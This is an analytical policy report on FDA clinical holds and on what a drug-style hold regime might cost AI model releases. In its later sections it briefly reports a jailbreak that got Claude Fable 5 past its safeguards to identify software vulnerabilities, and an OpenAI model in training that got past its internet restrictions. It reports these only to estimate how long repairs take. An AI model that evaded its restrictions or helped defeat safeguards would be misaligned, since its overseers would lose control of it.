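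FDA lets most applications proceed at the first review, though its hold rate ranges from about 8 percent for commercial cancer drugs to about 22 percent for cell and gene therapies. Its objections to new drugs usually concern missing information or precautions, which is fairly consistent with the finding that holds last longest when the sponsor has to produce new evidence or fix its manufacturing.

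The datasets differ most on the yearly number of holds and the typical length of a hold. The 2022 total was about 500 or about 750, depending on the dataset. Published median lengths range from 74 to 115 days, but the corrected median for fiscal 2013 could be as high as 341 days. Four gaps in the data explain much of the disagreement over length and also limit what readers can conclude from the hold rates.

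| Gap | Effect on the hold rate | Effect on the time to lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Holds still open when a study ends | None | Too short |
| Samples of announced holds only | No rate possible | Too short or too long |
| Applications withdrawn before a hold | Too low as a measure of FDA's objections | Delay left out altogether |
| Holds on running trials | First-review rate too low for a drug's whole development | Unclear, since many are partial |

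#### Open holds

Leaving out open holds makes durations look too short, but by different amounts in different studies. Of the applications held in fiscal 2013, 49 percent had not become active after a year. In the sample of announced cancer holds, 38 percent of the toxicity holds had ended in termination or were still in force, compared with about 20 percent of the 33 gene therapy holds in another sample. The published medians and averages can't show which group of drugs waits longest, because they understate the wait most for the groups with the most unresolved holds.

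A hold that is still open when a study ends isn't necessarily long, because FDA may have ordered it only a month earlier. Survival analysis, the usual statistical remedy, counts each open hold up to its last observed day. It requires the start date of every hold, including the unresolved ones.

#### Announced holds

Companies mostly announce the holds that matter to investors, so announced holds give a distorted picture of why FDA stops trials. Toxicity or a death was the reason for 74 percent of the announced cancer holds, while FDA cited an observed harmful effect in only about 14 percent of the holds on new applications in fiscal 2013. Part of that difference is real, because most of the announced holds were on trials already under way rather than on new applications.

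Average durations based on company announcements could be too long or too short. A company may never mention a hold that FDA lifts within weeks, which would raise the average. But a company that runs out of money during a hold may stop issuing updates or drop out of the sample, which would remove some of the longest holds and lower the average.

#### Withdrawn applications

A sponsor who expects a hold can withdraw the application, fix the problem and file again. Suppose 100 sponsors each file one application and FDA would put nine of the trials on hold. If three of those nine sponsors withdraw and later refile successfully, FDA ends up with 103 applications and six holds, a rate of 5.8 percent instead of 9 percent. The three sponsors may have lost as much time as they would have on hold.

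For cancer drugs, leaving out withdrawals makes little difference, since counting every withdrawal as an FDA objection would raise the 7.8 percent hold rate by at most about two percentage points. The effect is less clear for other drugs.

Some sponsors refile and restart FDA's thirty-day review even though the agency has no objection that would justify a hold. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*, published in June 2026, describes reviewers who comment on later trials when they review the first one. Some sponsors feel obliged to amend and resubmit their applications in response.

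#### Running trials

The first-review rate covers only the first thirty days of a process that takes years. Innovative drugs spent a median of about 8.3 years in clinical development from 2010 to 2020, according to *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment to FDA from the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety and effectiveness of medical products.

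In fiscal 2013, CDER imposed between 0.8 and 2.9 holds per 100 older INDs. If that risk stayed constant for 8.3 years, and a drug also faced an 8.9 percent risk of a hold at the start, its chance of at least one hold would be **between 15 and 29 percent**. This is a rough estimate, since some drugs go on hold repeatedly and most leave development much sooner. It is consistent with the only direct figure available, which is that 22.5 percent of recently approved cancer drugs from small companies had been on hold at some point.

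### Delay from the fear of a hold

Hold figures also leave out the time sponsors can lose trying to avoid a hold. Mikhail wrote in August 2026 that sponsors who fear holds "routinely over-submit data" because FDA's guidance was not written specifically for phase 1 trials. An unnecessary six-month study would not appear in any hold dataset, and if it satisfied FDA, the application would count as a success.

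FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), made the same complaint in a plan for faster early trials announced on 22 June. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) cites companies that submit more than six months of data on a drug's stability, when FDA needs only enough to cover the planned trial. Other companies describe a full commercial manufacturing process before anyone knows whether the drug works.

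Participants at a Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting explained why sponsors keep submitting more than they need to. They said reviewers rarely tell a sponsor to send less. A sponsor who brings a lean plan to a meeting with FDA gets no assurance that it is enough, and if the plan is overbuilt, the sponsor takes FDA's silence as approval. Other companies then copy the larger package. Congress created the foundation to support FDA's work, but a trade group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), paid for this invitation-only meeting, and many participants had an interest in lighter requirements.

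#### Why a sponsor would do the extra work

Avoiding delay does not by itself explain why a sponsor would spend six months on an unnecessary study. If a hold would last 300 days and an extra study takes 180, the study must cut the chance of a hold by more than 60 percentage points to save time on average. The overall hold rate is about 9 percent, so a cut that large is impossible for a trial with average risk.

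Sponsors might still be acting sensibly, for example if a hold does more than delay them. Participants told the foundation that holds damage a sponsor's reputation and finances out of proportion to the problem. A small company that needs its first human results to raise money might not survive a hold. Some of the extra data may also be necessary for later trials, in which case the sponsor has only done the work early.

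The risk of a hold without the extra study may be far higher than 9 percent. The 8.9 percent rate comes from the applications sponsors filed, including any surplus data they contained, so nobody can infer from it how often FDA would put applications with less data on hold.

#### The 380 days before filing

According to HHS, an average of 380 days pass between a sponsor's request for a meeting with FDA and the submission of its IND, with a range of almost 700 days. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, compares the 380-day average with 220 days in China.

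At 380 days, preparation takes much longer than FDA's thirty-day review. If each of the 125 applications FDA put on hold in fiscal 2013 had been delayed a full year, the average delay across all 1,410 applications would have been 32 days, about a twelfth of the preparation time.

But the figure doesn't show how much of the preparation was unnecessary. It includes up to 60 days of waiting for the meeting, as well as necessary animal studies, manufacturing and perhaps fundraising. The safety studies for an IND typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, so even a sponsor that did only the necessary work could need 380 days. The comparison with China doesn't isolate the effect of fearing a hold either, because Chinese companies also differ in their costs, staffing and access to contract laboratories.

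According to HHS, FDA believes sponsors could save "up to 6 to 12 months" by preparing only the data that a phase 1 trial requires. This is an expectation, not a study result. BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials* attributes the twelve-month saving to the Expedited IND Pilot, but the HHS plan attributes it to clearer requirements, which would apply to every sponsor.

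Over-submission also can't be the only problem, because the fiscal 2013 holds over missing manufacturing documents show that some sponsors send too little. Some of those sponsors may also send too much of something else. Clearer requirements could help with both problems.

#### Up to 13 months after filing

HHS also estimates that ethics review and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrolls, but it gives no average. Most of these steps would take time even if FDA had no power to impose holds.

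Part of this delay comes from the possibility of a hold. Some institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve a trial, wait until the IND is in effect before they read the protocol. Some hospitals refuse to start without written confirmation from FDA, even though the law lets a trial begin after thirty days without a response. Sponsors told the Reagan-Udall Foundation that they also have to explain to investors why they have no letter from FDA. In these cases, a trial that FDA never put on hold is still delayed until someone rules out a hold. The length of that delay is unknown.

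#### Questions on day 29

The lawyer Marc Scheineson told Pink Sheet that FDA's questions often start on day 29. If so, fixable problems could become holds because the sponsor has only one day left to address them. Some of the foundation's participants also complained that reviewers raised new objections to points FDA had seemed to accept at the earlier meeting.

These accounts are good evidence that late questions happen, but not that they are common. If late questions caused most holds, FDA would probably lift most holds quickly, but in fiscal 2013 it lifted only about a quarter within 111 days. FDA has both the dates of its questions and the outcomes, so it could settle this by comparing them.

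#### The case that review is not the barrier

The National Center for Health Research opposes the Expedited IND Pilot as FDA first proposed it. In July 2026 the center argued that FDA had not shown that its thirty-day review was a major barrier. It cited figures from fiscal 2013, when only 8.9 percent of applications went on hold and more than half of those became active within a year.

The center is right that the review itself can't directly explain why most American trials start slowly, since it stops only one application in eleven. But that rate is more than a decade old and well below the rate for cell and gene therapies, and "more than half" means 64 out of 125. The center also writes that most of the holds involved manufacturing deficiencies, but the share was just under half.

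The 8.9 percent rate also doesn't address Mikhail's complaint, which is about the months before filing. FDA largely agrees with the center that most of the time is spent outside the thirty days. In a webinar on 6 August, agency staff acknowledged that some of the biggest time savings may come from ethics review and contracting (Wicks (2026), in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*).

The center also objects that the time saved early on may be too small to matter against 8.3 years of clinical development. Saving six to twelve months would cut that time by 6 to 12 percent, which seems worthwhile if the estimate is right and trials remain as safe. Most usefully, the center asks FDA to publish current data on whether delays come from its own review or from incomplete submissions.

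### The Expedited IND Pilot as a test

The pilot will test whether earlier feedback prevents holds. The research institutions, which can be university hospitals or contract research companies, advise sponsors while they prepare the IND. Wicks explains that FDA comments on each part of the application in discussions, not through a formal filing in installments.

Once the complete IND arrives, FDA can clear the trial before the thirty days are up. Meanwhile, the research institution may arrange ethics review and contracts, so the trial is nearly ready to start when FDA clears it. When FDA (2026) announced the final design, it said it hopes the effects will include a lower risk of first-in-human trials going on hold. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, has since reported significant interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage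 trial pilot*.

If the pilot includes few drugs, its results could be hard to interpret. Even if the pilot had no effect, 20 ordinary drugs would have about a 15 percent chance of all avoiding a hold, based on the old rate of 8.9 percent. For 20 cell and gene therapies, which had a rate of 21.5 percent, the chance would be under 1 percent. The pilot will therefore provide better evidence about holds if it includes many of these therapies and FDA compares them with similar products outside it.

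Even a clear fall in holds would not prove that rolling feedback caused it. Sponsors in the pilot also get expert advisers, and those who volunteer may be better organized than the rest. FDA staff said in the webinar that they intend to "stay true" to the advice they give during the pilot, although such advice doesn't normally bind the agency. That commitment alone could prevent some holds. If more sponsors qualify than FDA can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and also track those it turns away, so that volunteers are compared with other volunteers.

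The time from the start of preparation to the first dose would measure the pilot's success better than the hold rate, because it would include any delay that the pilot merely moved to an earlier stage. FDA (2026) says the pilot aims to shorten this period. ACRO (2026), a trade association for contract research companies, supports the pilot but warns that the advisers could create new bottlenecks or shift existing ones. It wants FDA to publish the current number of applications and holds, and then the pilot's results for each type of adviser. ACRO deserves credit for requesting this comparison, because its members hope to be those advisers.

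The National Center for Health Research wants FDA to publish serious adverse events and the deficiencies that advisers missed. Publishing them matters because FDA expects sponsors to pay the advising institutions directly after the pilot. An adviser who wants repeat business has a reason to play down a problem, and FDA would then have to catch it.

### Renaming holds and recording decisions

Two of the Reagan-Udall Foundation's 17 recommendations bear directly on the hold figures. One is that FDA should confirm in writing, within the thirty-day review period, that a trial may proceed, and should give the reason, legal basis and suggested remedy for every hold. FDA's rules already require a written explanation of each hold, so the request about holds is mainly for fuller and more consistent letters.

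The same recommendation would replace "clinical hold" with "notice of additional information required" when FDA wants more information and nobody has yet taken the drug. The trial would still have to wait. The new name might lead investors to penalize companies less, which would reduce the incentive to over-submit, at least until investors learned what the notice meant.

Renaming some holds as notices would also distort the statistics unless FDA counted the two together. Many holds like those of fiscal 2013 would no longer count as holds, and the hold rate could fall by more than half without any trial starting sooner.

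The other recommendation is to record patterns in FDA's decisions. BIO is building a platform called BRIDGE for sponsors to describe their dealings with the agency. It could reveal inconsistent advice, but like the samples of announced holds, it would depend on what sponsors choose to report, and those with a grievance have more reason to take part.

The foundation also encourages FDA to track its own feedback internally. This would be far more valuable, since FDA sees every application, including those that sponsors withdraw. If FDA recorded how much data each sponsor filed beyond the minimum, it could check whether applications with less extra data go on hold more often. If they don't, sponsors are doing the extra work unnecessarily.

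### Harm that holds prevent

The hold studies count orders, reasons and days, but don't estimate how many people the holds saved from injury. The National Center for Health Research calls holds "a critical safeguard" but gives no number. That number can't be calculated from a count of holds, because the benefit depends on how many people would have taken the drug and how many of them it would have harmed.

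FDA cited an observed harmful effect in about 18 of the 125 holds from fiscal 2013. If each of those trials had enrolled 30 people and the drugs had seriously harmed 1 percent of them, the holds would have prevented about five serious injuries. At 20 percent, they would have prevented about 108. Both estimates depend on the sponsors otherwise running the trials unchanged, and on the trials never running later in a more dangerous form. They also leave out patients whom the drugs might have helped.

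Single cases don't settle whether holds help or harm patients either. In *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, Alvarado (2026) reported the second hold on RGX-121, a gene therapy for Hunter syndrome. The hold will have protected the children due to be treated next if the therapy caused the spinal growths at issue and they prove dangerous, but it will have kept those children from a treatment if the growths are harmless.

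FDA's involvement can also add risk. One participant at the Reagan-Udall meeting described a children's trial in which FDA insisted on a higher starting dose than the sponsor had proposed, so that every patient might benefit. The second and third groups developed reversible toxicity, and the program spent nearly a year on hold. This is one side's account of an unnamed drug, but a full estimate of the benefits of FDA's involvement would have to subtract such cases.

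The fear of a hold may also prevent harm. A sponsor who runs an extra animal study as a precaution may find that the drug is toxic and abandon it. The sponsor then never files an IND, so neither the hold figures nor HHS's 380 days would include the case. Before FDA encourages sponsors to drop a type of study, it would be useful to know how often such studies have changed sponsors' plans.

Measuring the benefit of holds would require comparing held trials with similar trials that went ahead. Trials that continue abroad during an American hold, as GH001's did, could serve as the comparison, but companies probably continue with the drugs they trust most. Comparing FDA's own review divisions might work better. Participants at the Reagan-Udall meeting thought some divisions were more flexible than others in comparable cases. If similar drugs reach strict and lenient divisions more or less by chance,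 FDA could compare how often serious injuries occurred in the trials each division let proceed, and how much delay each division imposed.

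## The delay a similar hold would cause to an AI model release

If a government reviewed AI models as FDA reviewed new drugs in fiscal 2013, the average model would come out about 51 days late, with 30 days due to the compulsory wait and 21 due to holds. About 91 percent of releases would wait only the 30 days, while about 4 percent would stay on hold for more than a year or never come out.

These figures assume that a developer files an application for a finished model and must wait thirty days to release it. On day thirty, the government either allows the release or puts it on hold. The figures also assume that these holds are as frequent and as long as CDER's were for new drugs. A real AI regulator might impose far more holds or far fewer, but the drug figures at least come from an agency that has used this power for decades.

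### The expected delay

The expected delay is the average over many releases:

**expected delay = wait + (hold rate × average length of a hold)**

The hold rate in fiscal 2013 was 125 out of 1,410, or 8.9 percent. The average length is harder to pin down. FDA lifted 64 of the holds within a year, after a median of 111 days, and Lapteva and Pariser followed the other 61 for only a year. Counting 111 days for each of the 64 and 365 days for each of the 61 gives:

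**average hold = (64 × 111 + 61 × 365) ÷ 125 = 235 days**

**expected delay = 30 + (0.0887 × 235) = 30 + 21 = 51 days**

This calculation takes two shortcuts. The first is using the median length of the 64 lifted holds instead of the mean, which makes little difference. Those holds lasted between 32 and 341 days, with a median of 111, so their mean must be between about 76 and 221 days. Holds would then add between 19 and 26 days per release. In Shields and Mittal's sample of gene therapy holds, the mean was 37 percent higher than the median, and the same ratio here would give 23 days.

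The 365-day cap matters much more, because about 16 of the 21 days come from the 61 holds it applies to. The cap makes 51 days a low estimate, because it counts holds still in force after a year as lasting only 365 days. If those 61 holds lasted two years each, the expected delay would be 67 days, and if they lasted three years, it would be 82. If some of the models were never released, no average could describe the delay. Any applications that sponsors dropped for business reasons inflate the estimate, because the hold did not cause all of that lost time.

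### How much the delay would vary

The average combines three very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of releases | Expected number in twenty releases | Time from filing to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 91.1% | 18.2 | 30 days |
| Hold lifted within a year | 4.5% | 0.9 | 62 to 371 days, typically about 141 |
| Hold not lifted within a year | 4.3% | 0.9 | More than 395 days, or never |

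In the table, a release without a hold takes 30 days, and one with the shortest hold in the fiscal 2013 data would take 62 in total, so no release takes 51 days. A developer who planned for a 51-day delay would overestimate it about nine times in ten and greatly underestimate it the rest of the time.

A developer or an industry that releases many models would still face holds regularly. With twenty releases a year, the expected number of holds is 1.8. If holds are independent, the chance of at least one is 84 percent (1 − 0.911²⁰), and of at least one that lasts more than a year, 59 percent.

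Twenty is a modest number for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Release notes* list eleven Claude models launched between January and October 2026, and Anthropic launched a twelfth in November. This counts Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, two versions of the same underlying model, as one. Twelve filings would give Anthropic a 67 percent chance of at least one hold in the year. The number of filings could be much lower if one application covered a whole family of models, as one IND covers the later trials of the same drug.

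Holds probably wouldn't be independent, because a developer's models share training methods and safeguards. When a child treated with RGX-111 developed a brain tumor, FDA also stopped trials of RGX-121, a similar therapy from the same company. Suppose the twenty releases came from five developers with four models each, and a problem with one model always stopped all four. The expected number of holds would still be 1.8 a year, but they would come in groups of four, and the chance of having any in a given year would fall to 37 percent.

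### With the figures for cancer drugs and gene therapies

The same calculation works for cancer drugs and for cell and gene therapies, the two kinds of product with their own hold rates. For cancer drugs, the rate comes from Manning and colleagues and the durations from Snyder and colleagues, leaving out three holds with miscellaneous reasons. For cell and gene therapies, the rate comes from FDA's letter to Congress, and the duration is the 6.2-month mean from Wills and colleagues for the 80 percent of holds that FDA had lifted. As before, every hold that FDA had not lifted counts as 365 days.

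| Basis | Hold rate | Average hold | Days that holds add per release | Expected delay with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, fiscal 2013 | 8.9% | 235 days | 21 | 51 days |
| Cancer drugs | 7.8% | 170 days | 13 | 43 days |
| Cell and gene therapies | 21.5% | 224 days | 48 | 78 days |

The difference in hold rates explains nearly all of the gap in delay per release between gene therapies and ordinary new drugs. With a hold rate of 8.9 percent, gene therapy hold durations would add 20 days per release, almost the same as the 21 days for ordinary new drugs in fiscal 2013. Predicting the delay from an AI rule therefore starts with estimating how often the government would object.

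At the gene therapy rate, the twenty releases would face an average of 4.3 holds a year, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. The 78 percent of releases not held would wait only the thirty days.

The bottom two rows are less reliable than the top one because they combine hold rates for new applications with durations from announced holds. The 365-day figure is also a cruder guess for holds still open when those studies ended.

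### Added delay and total delay

The total delay of 51 days is counted from the day the developer files. The added delay is how much later the model comes out than it would have without the rule. The two are equal only if the developer would otherwise have released the model on the day it filed.

Developers usually have some testing left to do, and a government review can run at the same time. If a developer files with 20 days of its own testing still to go, a thirty-day wait adds only 10 days. In general,

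**added delay = total delay − testing time left at filing**

or zero if the testing takes longer. With the fiscal 2013 figures, and assuming that the developer's own testing continues during any hold, the results are:

| Testing left at filing | Added delay without a hold | Average added delay, including holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 51 days |
| 20 days | 10 days | 31 days |
| 30 days | None | 21 days |
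| 60 days | None | 18 days |

Overlap with testing can eliminate the delay from the wait but hardly reduces the delay from holds, because most of that delay comes from holds that last longer than any plausible round of testing.

The large developers test their models before release. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as well as adversarial testing by outsiders, a company manager told Axios for *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it found that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a government review had run alongside those tests, it would have delayed Astra's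 release by less than thirty days, and perhaps not at all.

The overlap depends on what the government requires in the application. If the application must include the final model and all the test results, the developer has to finish testing before filing, and the whole wait becomes added delay. Drug sponsors similarly must complete their animal studies before they submit an IND. Developers could also delay filing by running unnecessary tests to avoid a hold, and neither column of the table would include that time.

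The calculation also treats every hold as a complete stop, although the 125 holds from fiscal 2013 include partial ones. A partial hold might delay an AI release very little, because the developer can switch off some of the model's abilities and release the rest. Axios reported that Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A developer with a hold on only one of those subjects could do the same and release on day thirty. Most users would notice no delay, but a security researcher who needed the blocked ability would have to wait until the hold was lifted.

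### How often frontier models come out

A delay of a few months matters more when new models come out every few weeks. The table lists the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) that three leading developers released in the year to November 2026.

| Model | Release | Days since the developer's previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
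| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
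| **Google** | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 89 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 147 |

**The median interval is 73 days**, and the mean is 72.

Most of the dates come from the developers. Anthropic's release notes cover its models up to Fable 5.1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the date of the latest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google keeps a dated log of changes to its Gemini service for programmers. The other OpenAI dates come from press coverage: Borish (2026) for GPT-5.5, Axios for GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) for GPT-6.2.

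Choosing which models to include takes some judgment. The table leaves out cheaper models that did not improve on their developer's best model, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as close to Fable 5 at half the price. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its flagship in July, but its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the frontier model and Sol as the one for everyday work. The table also does not account for the suspension of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July.

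Google's releases are the hardest to classify. The table includes Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google described it as its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and similar tasks. Google then released three more Flash models before Gemini 4 Argon, and counting them would split the 147-day gap between 3.5 Flash and Argon into intervals of 63, 23, 20 and 41 days. Google also made another frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, generally available on 10 November, 28 days after Argon, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Adding only Carbon would lower the median for all three developers slightly, to about 72 days.

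#### What the wait would change

A thirty-day wait equals about 40 percent of the typical interval between releases, but it wouldn't make releases less frequent. If every model were delayed equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, and users would always be thirty days behind. Some reviews would run at the same time. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out 12 days apart, so their reviews would have overlapped for 18 days.

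A thirty-day wait wouldn't change the order in which rivals release their models if it applied to all of them. From 5 March to 17 November 2026, the three developers together released a frontier model about every 23 days. If only one of them had to wait thirty days, a competitor would often release a model first.

#### What a hold would change

A hold could easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Suppose OpenAI had filed GPT-5.5 on its real release date, 23 April, and the government had put it on hold 30 days later for the median 111 days. OpenAI could not have released it until 11 September. If OpenAI had then filed GPT-5.6 Sol on its real release date, 9 July, and received no hold during the 30-day wait, the newer model would have come out on 8 August, more than a month before GPT-5.5. OpenAI would have had little reason to keep answering the government's questions about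 the older model.

If Claude Opus 4.5 had spent a full year on hold, Anthropic couldn't have released it until 24 December 2026. By then, Anthropic had released six stronger models.

Some models are available for less time than a typical hold lasts. Google shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, 111 days after releasing it. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days, less than the 62 days that the shortest hold and the wait would take together.

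Frequent releases therefore raise the cost of a hold to the developer, which may never earn anything from the model, but they lower the cost to users, who can wait for the next one. Suppose a developer files a better model every 73 days, and each has an independent 8.9 percent chance of a hold. Users who miss one model get at least the same abilities 73 days later, unless the next model also goes on hold. Allowing for several holds in a row, the average delay to users from holds is at most

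**73 × 0.0887 ÷ (1 − 0.0887) = 7 days**

instead of 21. This depends heavily on the next model not having the same problem. If the government objected to a developer's safeguards or to an ability that every later model would share, filing a new model wouldn't help, and the delay could be as long as the hold.

### Progress during the wait

Release dates show how often models change but not by how much. One measure of the change is how fast AI agents, models that carry out a task on their own, learn from feedback as they work. This learning speed roughly doubled every three months across successive generations of models in tests on 134 real-world tasks, from software engineering to scientific discovery, each with at least 12 hours of continuous work.

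At that pace, the learning speed of the best available model would rise by about 26 percent during a 30-day wait. It would reach 2.9 times its starting level after 141 days, the length of the wait plus a median hold, and about 20 times after 395 days.

By the end of a median hold of 111 days, an AI model that had matched its best rivals at the start could therefore be competing with models that learned more than twice as fast as it did.

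These factors apply to one skill, and models may improve more slowly at others. The figure for 395 days is the least certain because it assumes the same pace continues for more than a year. All of the factors also assume that research continues at the same speed during the hold. That is likely if the rule covers only public release, since the developer could keep using the model to build the next one. A rule that also stopped internal use would slow the developer's research and might delay its next model too. The 51-day average does not include that further delay.

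## Whether the drug figures carry over to AI models

The 51-day estimate assumes that a government would object to AI models as often as FDA objects to drugs, that developers would need as long to fix the problems, and that reviewers would answer as fast. The weakest of these assumptions is the one about repair time, because three AI stoppages in 2026 lasted between 11 and 18 days, while the shortest hold in the fiscal 2013 data lasted 32. The hold rate could be much higher or much lower than 8.9 percent, depending mostly on the legal grounds for a hold. More than half of the 51 days comes from the thirty-day wait, which the main federal bill on AI does not include.

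### How often a government would object

FDA's rate comes from one year's 1,410 applications, which reviewers judged against long-established guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together released sixteen frontier models in the year to November 2026. At FDA's rate, a government would put one or two of those models on hold, and each decision would change the rate by about six percentage points.

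The US government still intervened twice that year, even without compulsory review. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and to Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Two in sixteen is 12.5 percent, but allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 2 to 38 percent. That range includes the rates for cancer drugs, ordinary new drugs and gene therapies.

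One reason to expect a high rate of holds is that nobody has settled what a safe model must withstand. Developers have no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. As a result, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so a regulator who treated each weakness as grounds for a hold would stop every release. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the conclusion follows if every safeguard does have such a weakness.

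Holds could be less common for AI models because there are few developers. Many of the held cancer drugs came from inexperienced sponsors, whereas an AI developer that files several times a year would soon learn what reviewers want. But working with the government before launch doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid a hold. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release, and the US government still stopped the model three days after launch.

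The legal grounds for a hold probably matter more than either of these. If FDA could have imposed only the 18 or so holds from fiscal 2013 that involved an observed harmful effect, its hold rate would have been 1.3 percent instead of 8.9 percent. An AI law that requires the government to show danger should therefore produce few holds, while one that lets it object to missing information could produce as many as gene therapy has, at least until the guidance matures.

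The number of filings for AI models is also uncertain. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same from the first trial to sale, while a developer may change a model's training, tools and safeguards after release. If each change needed its own filing, there would be more holds even if the share of filings put on hold stayed the same.

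### How long a repair would take

Most of FDA's reasons for a hold have a rough equivalent in AI. The repair times below are estimates that assume the developer already has the staff and computing power.

| FDA's reason | Equivalent for an AI model | Likely time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document, such as a certificate of analysis | No test results for the exact version due for release | Days, if the developer has run the tests |
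| Missing precaution, such as a rule for stopping the trial | No monitoring for misuse, or no means of switching off a dangerous ability | Days to weeks |
| Inadequate test, such as an animal study in the wrong species | No test for a known hazard, or one that made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities | Days to weeks, but months if the test needs human participants |
| Observed danger, such as toxicity in animals | The model gives real help with an attack, or evades its developer's control | Weeks if a new safeguard is enough, otherwise unknown |

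AI models differ most from drugs in how quickly a developer can make up for inadequate tests. GH Research took more than a year to finish the animal studies for its inhaled antidepressant, and spending more money would not have made the animals age faster. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model through a missing test at once, but that doesn't help when the test measures how people behave with the model over months.

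#### The order on Fable 5

The closest thing so far to a clinical hold on an AI model is the government's 12 June order on Fable 5. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after **18 days**, and users regained access the next day.

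This may have been an easy case. By Anthropic's account, much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the company only had to block one technique, not remove a dangerous ability. The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, a drawback of the repair that a count of days leaves out.

The order began as what FDA would call a partial hold, since it covered only foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A partial hold on an AI model therefore causes little disruption only if the developer can separate the restricted users or abilities from the rest. The government later eased the order in stages. It approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later.

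#### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Both pauses were voluntary, and neither was a ban on releasing a model, so they are evidence about how long it takes to fix a problem but not about how a regulator would behave.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment and followed a security incident during testing and early warnings about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its research systems and extend its monitoring.

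The second pause began after a model in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only after confirming the repair and attacking its own system in further tests. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

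These short pauses suggest that a well-staffed developer can repair its security and monitoring in about two weeks. However, OpenAI decided for itself what counted as fixed. An outside reviewer might have asked for more, and would have needed time to read OpenAI's response.

The two pauses are also both ones that ended. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and many smaller jobs had not resumed. Averaging only the finished pauses would leave out those still open, which is the same mistake as treating 111 days as the typical length of a drug hold. The unresolved problem was also the hardest kind, because it concerned the model's behavior rather than the computers around it.

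A pause in training doesn't delay a release by the same number of days. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the first pause. But the company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the cost is permanent, because OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work being monitored.

#### What shorter repairs would do to the estimate

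If AI holds lasted 18 days and a government held every release, the average delay would be 18 days per release, less than the 21 days that holds add at FDA's rate and duration. If the government held 8.9 percent of releases, the average would be 1.6 days.

A few long holds would change this. Suppose a government held 20 percent of releases, and nine in ten of these holds lasted 18 days while the tenth lasted a year:

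**0.20 × (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 365) = 10.5 days per release**

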